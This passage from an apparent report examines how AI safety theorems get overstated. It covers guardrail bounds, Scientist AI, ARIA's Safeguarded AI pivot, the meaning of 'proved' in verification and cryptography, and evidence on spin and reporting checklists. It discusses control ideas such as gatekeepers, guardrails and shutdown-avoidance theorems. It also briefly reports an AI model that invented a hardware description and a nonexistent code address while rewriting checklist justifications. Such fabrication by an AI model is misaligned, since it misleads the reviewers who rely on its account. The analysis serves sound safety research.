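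Even a guardrail that knew the hidden code let the agent die often when it permitted a 10% risk per action. Over 25 turns, the total risk of death can reach 93%. Keeping it below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. The theorem bounds only the risk of single actions, so whoever sets the limit has to account for the number of actions.

### From the bound to "Scientist AI"

The paper's abstract is one of the most accurate in this area. The title is a question, and the abstract says that such bounds "could be used" to reject dangerous actions and ends with the open problems that remain before a guardrail is practical. It omits the condition about prior weight, but the introduction states it plainly. The one careless phrase is "only requirement" in the introduction, which refers to a process that produces information about harm. The paper leaves this process "to future work", though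 it is a large part of the problem.

The theorem is part of a larger plan. In February 2024, Yoshua Bengio proposed a "cautious scientist AI with convergent safety bounds". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea of Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One proposed use is to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely.

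This paper's claims are also mostly careful. Its subtitle is a question about whether Scientist AI can offer "a safer path", and the paper says the approach "might" bring the benefits of AI while avoiding major risks. It is less consistent about agency. In one place it presents strategies to "ensure" that the system remains non-agentic, but in another it says similar methods "reduce the risk" of agency emerging. The second wording is better, since the theorem about the guardrail doesn't show that a trained system will lack goals.

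The theorem applies to exact probabilities, which no computer can calculate for a realistic range of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them, but acknowledge that the network will make mistakes and that an agent might learn to exploit them. The bound is therefore a reason to think the Scientist AI design makes sense, but it does not yet apply to any system that someone could build.

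Hatfield-Dodds also points out that someone can make an AI that is meant to be only a tool work as part of an agent, even if the AI has no goals. They can ask it which action would be best, send the answer to a robot and repeat. A guardrail could check each action, but only if the person who builds the loop chooses to install one.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas was to be a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original programme thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI*, was subtitled "Constructing safety by design". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) promised a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, for example when balancing an electricity grid, and act as "a safety guarantee". The programme's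 political aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped choosing teams for the second phase of the part of the programme that was to develop the AI for this system. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had come to think that the selection would probably end with no successful team. General AI models were improving so quickly that a special effort to develop the necessary abilities no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA would instead expand its tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

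ARIA said its conviction in the vision was unchanged, and its explanation doesn't suggest that anyone had found the original plan impossible. But the new plan would guarantee something different. Verifying a firewall could prove that only messages with the right credentials get through, but not that the operator who holds the credentials, or an AI advising the operator, will send a sensible message.

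Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became technical advisor, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools and makes cybersecurity the first application. It also says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. It now mainly promises that people will be able to check what AI produces, such as software, chip designs and control systems.

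This is closer to what formal methods have already achieved. Hatfield-Dodds had described verified software as a good idea but not a substitute for work on AI safety. In the revised thesis, Ammann writes that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will still have to check. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show human reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

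## How program verification and cryptography argued over the word "proved"

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme now promises software that people can check. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about what such checks prove, and cryptographers had a similar argument in the 2000s. In both fields, the word "proved" caused the most trouble when buyers or standards bodies heard that something was proved but not under what conditions.

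### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read the proofs. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED". They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere. Even then, mistakes can survive for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before anyone found the flaw.

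They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people strip out safeguards because they believe a system can't fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language made for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for its first enjoyable article since 1973 and for explaining why not to look for proofs of the company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, commenting later on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), credited the article with excellent observations but complained that it compared sensible engineers who ignored verification with only the most naive advocates of verification.

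Computers can now check proofs that nobody would read, which answers the main argument made by De Millo and colleagues. They also predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real program, and they were wrong. Their less famous objection has held up better: no proof covers the step from a customer's informal requirement to a formal program.

In *Program verification* (1988), James Fetzer, whose claim that verification was impossible in principle came up at the start, accepts proofs about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause things to happen in a physical machine. *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter with several signatories, replied that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. That was probably true of most researchers, but a British company was by then advertising a microprocessor with a formal specification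 and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

### What had been proved about VIPER

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed the VIPER chip (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. Its designers described it at four levels: what each instruction does, the major steps in carrying out an instruction, the main blocks of the processor, and the logic gates. To prove the gates correct, they had to prove that each level correctly implemented the one before it.

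| Link | What researchers did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to major steps | A machine-checked proof with over a million inferences | The proof never evaluates the arithmetic |
| Instructions to blocks | Derived what the blocks do for each instruction | A proof that this matches what the instructions should do |
| Blocks to gates | Simulated more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |

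Avra Cohn of Cambridge University, who did the machine-checked work, set out its limits in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. Cohn points out that the top-level description left out resets and what happens when the memory doesn't respond. A complete proof would therefore not have covered those features, although some of them were there for safety.

Cohn also found errors in the two most abstract descriptions. In one, the processor checked whether the previous instruction, rather than the one it had just fetched, was legal. The chips didn't have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. A proof about Cohn's models would therefore have been only indirect evidence about the chips.

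Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, reviewed the whole chain for NASA and concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They still thought its designers had specified it more thoroughly than ordinary engineers would have. In the report's foreword, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, wrote that RSRE had since repeated the gate-level check with a better tool, which confirmed all but one part of a newer version of VIPER. That narrowed the last gap in the table but did not close the middle one. Kershaw also accepted Fetzer's point that nobody can strictly claim a "proof" of a physical device.

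An Australian company building railway crossing controls with VIPER was threatening to sue for misrepresentation, according to a *Computer Weekly* article that Windley (1990) forwarded in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Charter Technologies, which held the licence to sell the technology, claimed that it had not seen Cohn's critical 1988 report until mid-1989. The Ministry called the matter one of "interpretation of the words".

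In 1991 Charter sued the Ministry. That May, a defence minister told Parliament that there was a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, that nobody had found an error in its design, and that the Ministry had no safety-critical system using it (Hansard 1991). Three years earlier, the Ministry had expected to have VIPER in critical equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard 1988). Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no judge ruled on what "proved" means.

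The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who followed the dispute, distinguishes two kinds of proof in *Proof and the computer* (1996): formal proof, the logician's chain of explicit steps, and rigorous argument, the kind that persuades mathematicians. People applying different standards could honestly disagree about VIPER. But this doesn't justify the advertisement, because the argument had gaps by either standard.

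Cohn argued that nobody should call a system "verified" without saying how detailed the models were, which behaviours they left out and what the proof assumed about normal operation. Cohn wanted promotional material to include these details too, because assumptions are most easily omitted there.

### A list of what could still go wrong

The developers of seL4 follow that advice. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its code does what its specification says. The second sentence of the abstract of *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* lists what the proof assumes to be correct: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code.

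seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* goes into more detail. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of boot code lie outside the proof. So do devices that write directly to memory, which could overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers state plainly that real hardware has others, such as differences in timing. For one part of the argument about memory, they tell readers "you have to trust us".

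The list of assumptions also gave researchers specific problems to work on. An automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for some processors, so the proof for those processors no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

Some evidence suggests that the proof itself helped. seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years they have found no failures of functional correctness in the 10,000 lines of verified code, but have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. These are their own figures, and unverified code may simply be harder to get right. Outsiders used about six years of processor time to search for programs that CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, translated wrongly. They reported in 2011 that CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they found no such errors.

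A specification can still be wrong. The seL4 developers test verified code partly to check whether the specification describes what they meant, and an earlier seL4 page warns that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

### Turning an attacker into a solver

Cryptographers make a different kind of claim because people will try to break their systems. Their proofs are usually security reductions, which show how to turn any successful attack on a scheme into a way of solving a well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. No such attack is possible if nobody can solve the problem. The containment theorem is also a reduction, turning a harm detector into a halting detector. But Turing proved that halting detectors can't exist, whereas the belief that factoring is hard rests mainly on decades of failed attempts.

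The conversion from attacker to solver can also be wasteful. Suppose a forger of digital signatures makes $2^{60}$ computations, and the solver has to guess which one matters. The solver then succeeds $2^{60}$ times less often than the forger. If no solver has more than a $2^{-80}$ chance in the time available, the forger's chance is at most

$$2^{60} \times 2^{-80} = 2^{-20}$$

or about one in a million. If the best solver's chance is $2^{-50}$ instead, the same calculation gives a bound of 1,024, which is vacuous. An author could call the scheme "provably secure" in both cases.

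In "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", a paper that circulated from 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected that the name "provable security" suggests certainty to people outside the field. They also criticized how long errors in proofs went undetected. OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, was published with a security proof in 1994 and was adopted in widely used standards. Around 2000, Victor Shoup showed that the proof didn't cover an attacker who can submit altered encrypted messages and see how they decrypt. Other researchers then found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, but with a looser security bound.

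A case from 2005 looks very much like the Titanic effect. Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. Its proof appeared to make one check on incoming keys unnecessary, so the protocol left it out. Menezes found attacks that exploited the missing check to recover a user's private key. He had helped design the older protocol HMQV was meant to improve on, so he was hardly neutral, but that doesn't affect whether the attacks work.

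Oded Goldreich answered Koblitz and Menezes in an essay, "On Post-Modern Cryptography". He wrote that it felt "ridiculous" to answer such a claim, defended rigorous analysis as the only approach compatible with science, and called his opponents reactionary. After Koblitz repeated the criticism in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2007, several cryptographers sent letters of protest, including Jonathan Katz, who called the article "snobbery at its purest".

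The technical disagreement was smaller than this suggests. Mihir Bellare, a leading advocate of such proofs, had written in the 1990s that one doesn't really prove a scheme secure, and he sometimes called the work "reductionist security". Goldreich also knew the proofs' limits well. Many security proofs treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, as if its outputs were random. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are provably secure under this assumption but insecure with every real hash function. The schemes are artificial, but they show that the assumption can fail completely.

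The remaining dispute was whether errors and useless bounds were the fault of the method or of the people using it. Goldreich seems right that abandoning proofs would have made things worse, since Shoup found the gap in OAEP's security proof by checking a precise claim. Koblitz and Menezes were right that a buyer learned very little from the phrase "provably secure".

### OCB2

In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a fast method for encrypting messages and detecting forgeries, along with a proof of its security. It became part of an international standard in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable two-block message can forge a one-block message that the receiver will always accept as genuine. Under the published bound, the chance of a forgery after such a short exchange should have been below one in $10^{30}$.

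OCB2 treats the last block of a message differently from the others. The proof relied on an earlier result that holds only if an attacker can never get both treatments at the same position under the same starting value. But an attacker can get both at the first position by having a two-block message encrypted and then submitting a one-block ciphertext for decryption under the same starting value. The single block of that ciphertext is treated as a last block.

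Within weeks, other researchers extended the attack to read secret messages. The standards body removed OCB2, and the researchers published a repaired version with a new proof. The attacks didn't affect OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2.

This proof was wrong rather than overstated. It had been through the social process that De Millo and colleagues trusted, including publication at a major conference and standardisation, and the error still lasted three years longer than Kempe's. The advocates of machine checking have the better case here, because a proof checker would not have let anyone apply the earlier result until someone had shown that its condition held.

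### Bounds with numbers in them

Cryptographers once stated most security theorems asymptotically: an efficient attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as keys get longer. That doesn't tell an engineer whether a particular key is long enough. From the mid-1990s Bellare, Rogaway and others promoted concrete security, which gives the attacker's maximum chance of success as a formula containing the actual sizes. For several common ways of encrypting long messages, the bound is roughly

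$$\Pr(\text{break}) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2^n} + \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the number of blocks encrypted with one key, $n$ is the number of bits in a block, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance of breaking the underlying cipher itself. With 64-bit blocks, the first term reaches 1 after $2^{32}$ blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, and the guarantee is gone. With 128-bit blocks, the first term is still only $2^{-64}$ after the same number of blocks.

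In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that the 64-bit limit matters in practice by recovering a login cookie from a web connection that used the old cipher Triple-DES, after capturing about 785 gigabytes of traffic. Anyone could have calculated from the proof's formula that it offered no protection at that volume. TLS 1.3, the 2018 standard for secure web connections, includes such a calculation. For one common cipher, it allows about 24 million full-size records per key, to keep the attacker's advantage near $2^{-57}$.

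The formula is useful only together with an attacker model, which specifies what the attacker can see, what they can ask for and what counts as success. The model needs a name so that people can state exactly what a proof covers. OAEP's original proof held against a weaker attacker than the one people had in mind, and Shoup could identify exactly which attacker that was.

These examples show that engineers use the numbers, but they aren't a controlled test of whether the habit prevents failures. Concrete bounds also depend on the proof being right, and OCB2 had a concrete bound whose proof was wrong.

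### Words without an agreed definition

AI safety researchers could adopt some of these habits without waiting for better theorems. Nayebi, for example, could have stated the discount rates for which the multi-round corrigibility theorem holds. Researchers working on local robustness already specify the attacker and give concrete numbers, as cryptographers do.

For most of the other theorems, the difficulty comes earlier, in defining the property to be proved. Cryptographers agree that a forgery is a message that the receiver accepts although the key's owner never produced it. When Inoue and Minematsu produced a forgery against OCB2, nobody could defend the scheme by disputing the definition. Cryptographers needed years of revisions to reach definitions like this, but they could test each candidate against what everyone agreed were attacks.

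"Harm" and "power" have no shared definition in these papers. Harm is one labelled operation in the containment proof and an event with a probability in Bengio and colleagues' bound. In Turner and colleagues' theorems, an agent can have "power" without making anyone else worse off. Panigrahy and Sharan could replace "safe" with "accurate" and leave their theorems almost unchanged. A published list of assumptions would help readers of all these papers, but they still couldn't tell from it whether two theorems about "safe" agents concern the same property.

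## What experiments show about readers, abstracts and reporting rules

A list of assumptions helps only readers who notice it and adjust their view of the result. Medical researchers have tested how exaggerated abstracts affect doctors and how exaggerated press releases affect the news. None of the experiments below used a theorem, although one used an equation.

### An equation that meant nothing

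After moving from pure mathematics to social science, Kimmo Eriksson came to suspect that people there admired mathematics they couldn't follow. For *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), he paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to rate the quality of two published abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a final sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. It contained an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

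The equation raised the average rating by 4.7 points, but the effect depended on what people had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The technical group had only 69 people, so a true gain of up to about three points is still possible in that group. Experience didn't seem to help, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects a lack of mathematical training is the cause but did not test this, and the groups may differ in other ways.

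A policy adviser with a degree in law or politics probably resembles the third group more than the first. The experiment suggests that some readers give credit for mathematics without checking whether it is relevant, which is a reason to worry about irrelevant theorems. But the equations in safety papers are meaningful, and the experiment doesn't show how readers respond when an abstract overstates a relevant theorem.

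### Slanted abstracts and added caveats

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues collected published abstracts that had spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They rewrote the abstracts without the spin, then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an original and 150 to read a rewritten version.

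Clinicians who read the originals rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the trials as slightly less rigorous, so they may have sensed that something was wrong and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment. These were not naive readers, because the researchers had recruited authors of trials, trial investigators and grant reviewers. (The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* got the design backwards, reporting that the researchers had rewritten abstracts to *add* spin.)

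The effect may be larger for the public. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, tested news stories on patients and caregivers, with 300 people in each trial. Participants rated how likely the treatment was to help patients. Spin raised the average rating from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 10 for stories about laboratory and animal research, and from 5.8 to 7.6 for stories about early human trials.

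Adding a caveat to the abstract had much less effect. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) reports a trial in which 300 clinicians each read one of 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment. Half the clinicians read a version with one or two extra sentences beginning "This review is limited by". Their average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.6 in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial makes it unlikely that the extra sentences lower average confidence by a full point.

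The caveat may have had so little effect because the clinicians already had little confidence in these reviews. The researchers also left each abstract's conclusion unchanged, whereas Boutron's team had removed spin from the conclusion. The two trials used different abstracts, so comparing them gives only weak evidence, but it suggests that a theorem's main condition should go in the sentence that states the result, not in a separate sentence about limitations.

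*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of research on spin, found that only two of 35 reports had examined how it affects readers.

### From the press office to the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. A claim counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

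| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News with it, if the release had it | News with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. An exciting topic might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But journalists write from press releases, so at least some of the link is probably causal.

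Exaggeration also brought universities little or no extra coverage. For claims about causes, 57% of the exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues collected draft press releases from nine British press offices. They randomly assigned 312 of the drafts to receive suggestions for matching the main claims to the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could establish a cause, both, or neither. The press officers could accept or reject the suggestions.

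| Outcome | Random assignment: with and without suggestions | Final text: with and without careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claims in the news that matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| News stories with a statement about causality | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

The left-hand comparison is the only true experiment, and its only statistically significant difference was a small one in headlines. Many press officers were already writing carefully, so the groups' releases were much alike. The right-hand comparison shows larger differences but has the same weakness as the 2014 study. In the experiment, suggestions for more careful claims did not detectably affect coverage, which was 55% with or without them.

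*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases that overstated a cause fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the study by Sumner and colleagues came out. Press officers may have become more careful because of the earlier criticism, but both figures are imprecise and the fall may have had other causes.

### Does this apply to theorems?

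The general pattern probably holds for theorems too, because people also learn about them from abstracts and journalists from press releases. The containment headlines, which followed an exaggerated press release, fit the pattern better than the "kill switch" headlines, but two cases don't show how common it is.

The effects are unlikely to be the same size for theorems. A clinician who reads a slanted abstract about a cancer drug knows roughly how such trials work and can discount the conclusion. Few readers know what a communicating Markov decision process is, so spin about a theorem may mislead them more. On the other hand, readers may pay less attention to a theorem about shutdown, because nobody has to choose a treatment based on it.

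Sumner and colleagues could also use the peer-reviewed paper as their baseline. For theorems, this would miss a lot of exaggeration, because a press release that repeated the title "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" would count as accurate. Researchers would have to compare each claim with the theorem itself. They could use simple rules, such as checking whether "in the limit" has been dropped or "no algorithm works for every program" has become "nothing works". In the 2014 study, coding each paper with its press release and news took three to four hours, so a similar study of safety theorems seems feasible.

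Researchers could use Panigrahy and Sharan's retitled paper for a direct test. They could give half the readers the abstract about "safe" systems and half the one about "accurate" systems, then ask both groups whether the paper shows that safe AI is impossible.

### Mathematics that impresses

Lipton, who wrote "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" with Steinhardt, recalls an experienced colleague telling him that an early paper of his needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not defending it. Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for a mixture of words and symbols that are only loosely connected. Vague words hide gaps in the mathematics, and the mathematics makes a weak argument look strong.

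Eriksson's technically trained participants were not impressed by the nonsense equation, which seems to be evidence against this, though a tired reviewer facing a plausible equation is in a different position. Lipton and Steinhardt draw on examples and experience but give no counts, and they say they are speculating about whether the problem is getting worse and why.

They also give examples of good practice, such as the paper that introduced dropout, a technique for training neural networks. It compares dropout to sexual reproduction but keeps this speculation in a section headed "Motivation". Orseau and Armstrong could have done the same with their remark about superintelligence.

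Loaded terms are harder to fix once a paper has introduced them. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that later authors must either use the misleading term or replace it, and both cause confusion. Careful wording may not prevent exaggeration either. One paper limited its claim of "human-level" performance to a particular set of images, but popular articles continued to describe image classifiers as better than people.

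### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS introduced its current type of author checklist in 2021. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection, and that reviewers should reward openness about limitations. NeurIPS now rejects papers unread if they have no checklist.

In its checklist item on theory, NeurIPS asks for complete proofs and for every assumption behind each theorem. In the item on claims, which matters more for abstracts, it asks authors to match their claims to the results in "how much the results can be expected to generalize", and to state their contributions in the abstract and introduction "along with any important assumptions and limitations". Authors may include aspirations if the paper makes clear that it doesn't achieve them.

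If authors followed this rule strictly, many of the overstatements in this field would disappear. But authors decide which assumptions are important, and they may think that mentioning one in the introduction is enough. The original off-switch paper mentions its assumption of human rationality there, and Bengio and colleagues do the same with their condition on prior weight.

Reviewers have only limited instructions to look for the problem. NeurIPS (2026) asks them to judge a theory paper's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. A finite, fully observable world is a normal assumption in reinforcement learning theory, so it passes this test easily, even if the abstract is about robots in factories. In the same guidelines, NeurIPS praises new definitions that give researchers "a new vocabulary", but doesn't ask reviewers to check whether the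 words are misleading.

Most evidence on compliance with reporting rules concerns experiments, not theorems. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analyses 10,405 checklist responses from language-processing conferences and finds that authors reported more details after the checklist was introduced. Part of the increase may be generous self-assessment, because the later figures are the authors' own answers, while the earlier ones come from researchers who checked papers by hand. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) covers 3,124 papers from a 2025 conference. In the main track, authors complied more with questions about reproducibility than with those about ethics and social impact, and most dismissed the risks of their own work.

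*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that an author who invented results can still tick "yes" for every question. This is a smaller problem for theorems, because a reviewer can compare the abstract with the theorem in the same document, without repeating any experiment.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, report an experiment in which authors submitted 234 papers to an AI assistant that compared their checklist answers with the paper. Over 70% of those who answered a later survey found it useful, although inaccuracy was their most common complaint. Authors used the assistant twice on 40 papers. Between the two attempts, they changed at least one checklist answer for 22 of these papers and at least one written justification for 39. The experiment had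 no control group, so it can't show whether the assistant caused these changes, and changes to a checklist don't necessarily mean that the paper improved.

The researchers then had another AI model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. According to a summary by NeurIPS (2024), this improved the assistant's verdicts on 14 of the 15 questions. The model had invented a description of the hardware and a web address for code that didn't exist.

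### What authors could write instead

The easiest improvement is to name the strongest assumption in the abstract's main claim. For Nayebi's multi-round theorem, this could be "for agents that value the next round at less than a tenth of the present one". The strongest assumption is not always obvious, and authors may be tempted to name a harmless one instead, so a reasonable rule is to take the abstract's example and name any assumption that fails there. Under this rule, Orseau and Armstrong would have had to mention permanent damage to the button.

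Neutral names would help readers who never reach the definitions. Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals in their formula, but listeners can't hear the capitals in a talk, and the paper's title uses the ordinary word. "Average achievable reward" would be closer to the definition, but it would be harder to remember, and people searching for work on power-seeking might miss the paper. Lipton and Steinhardt don't want to ban suggestive terms altogether. A good compromise might be to use the familiar word for the motivation and a plain one for the property in the theorem. For example, a paper could give safety as its motivation and prove that a pump is "dose-capped".

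Authors could also state what the theorem does not show. The limitations trial gives little reason to expect this to change expert readers' minds, but the press-release study suggests that news stories may repeat it. When a release included a statement about causality, a fifth of the news stories did too, and otherwise almost none did. Authors can't list everything a theorem doesn't show, so the statement should address the mistake readers are most likely to make. For the containment theorem, one sentence would be enough: "This does not show that a particular AI system cannot be contained."

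Safety researchers could state their theorems flatly and hedge only the step to real machines. "We prove that the optimal policy avoids shutdown in this model, which may indicate a risk in trained agents" is clearer than "Our results suggest that agents may avoid shutdown". This would also address the common objection that abstracts will become too hedged. If every abstract includes a warning that real systems may differ from the model, readers will learn to skip it, and good results will sound as doubtful as weak ones. Adams and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for strong wording where the evidence was strong and cautious wording elsewhere.

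Authors who prove a bound could give at least one numerical example, as cryptographers do with concrete security. Because they might choose flattering numbers, the example should use the settings of their own experiments if they ran any. They could also say where the bound becomes vacuous, which happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.001 in Bengio and colleagues' gambling game. A loose bound can make a good method look bad, so authors should also report the measured failure rate. If a guarantee is purely asymptotic, "we give no bound for any finite time" is informative enough.

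Corrections are harder, because an author may come to doubt a theorem's relevance without finding any mistake in it. Turner's disclaimers show that authors can add a note expressing such doubts themselves, but people who have already saved or cited the paper won't see it. If the note looked like a retraction, fewer authors would write one. A dated comment next to the abstract, saying that the proof stands but the author now doubts its relevance, would be fairer. Later surveys could also remove exaggerated claims and replace suggestive names, as Lipton and Steinhardt suggest. That doesn't depend on the original authors changing their minds, but it may take years.

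Some of Lipton and Steinhardt's early readers worried that higher standards would slow research or keep out unusual ideas. Lipton and Steinhardt replied that most of their suggestions take only a few extra days, and that an idea that can't meet the standards is still worth sharing. The changes above would usually take less time. The bigger drawback may be harm to the author's career, because a numerical example can reveal that a bound is vacuous, and a plain title attracts less attention. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations, but they may not follow that instruction.

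### When a machine checks the proof

AI systems now write many proofs, and programs such as Lean can check them. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, as long as the checker works. Reviewers then don't have to check the proof themselves, which they never did completely, since NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line.

Checking a proof by computer also exposes hidden assumptions. Nayebi's proof assumes, without stating it, that waiting never disables the switch. A proof checker would not have accepted the proof until the author proved that assumption or added it to the theorem's conditions. The checklist relies on authors to report whether they have stated every assumption, while Lean rejects any proof that depends on an unstated one.

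But a checker would have missed the faulty definition in the paper's first version, which counted a switch with cut wires as working. Proofs based on a wrong definition can still be valid, so only someone who knew what a working switch was could have noticed the problem.

As proofs become easier to produce, so do irrelevant theorems. An author who wants to impress reviewers can ask an AI for a theorem, and the label "machine-checked" may make it more impressive. Eriksson's results suggest that readers without technical training would be the most impressed, although nobody in that experiment saw such a label. A correct theorem is also weaker evidence than it used to be that its author thought hard about the problem.

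Proofs that take little effort to produce can help people test definitions. Before proving that an insulin pump is safe, its engineers could ask an AI to prove that a pump that never delivers insulin is safe too. The proof takes one line and shows that the definition of safety is wrong. Authors could publish a few machine-checked examples with each definition, including one system that rightly satisfies it and one that rightly fails it. They could also remove a theorem's assumptions one at a time and have an AI search for counterexamples, which would help them decide which assumption to state in the abstract.

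Reviewers could read such examples much faster than the full proof. They would still have to judge whether the cases were difficult enough, because a definition can pass every test its author thought of and still be wrong. The designers of the early-warning station at Thule could have tested their specification against many kinds of missile and aircraft without including the moon.
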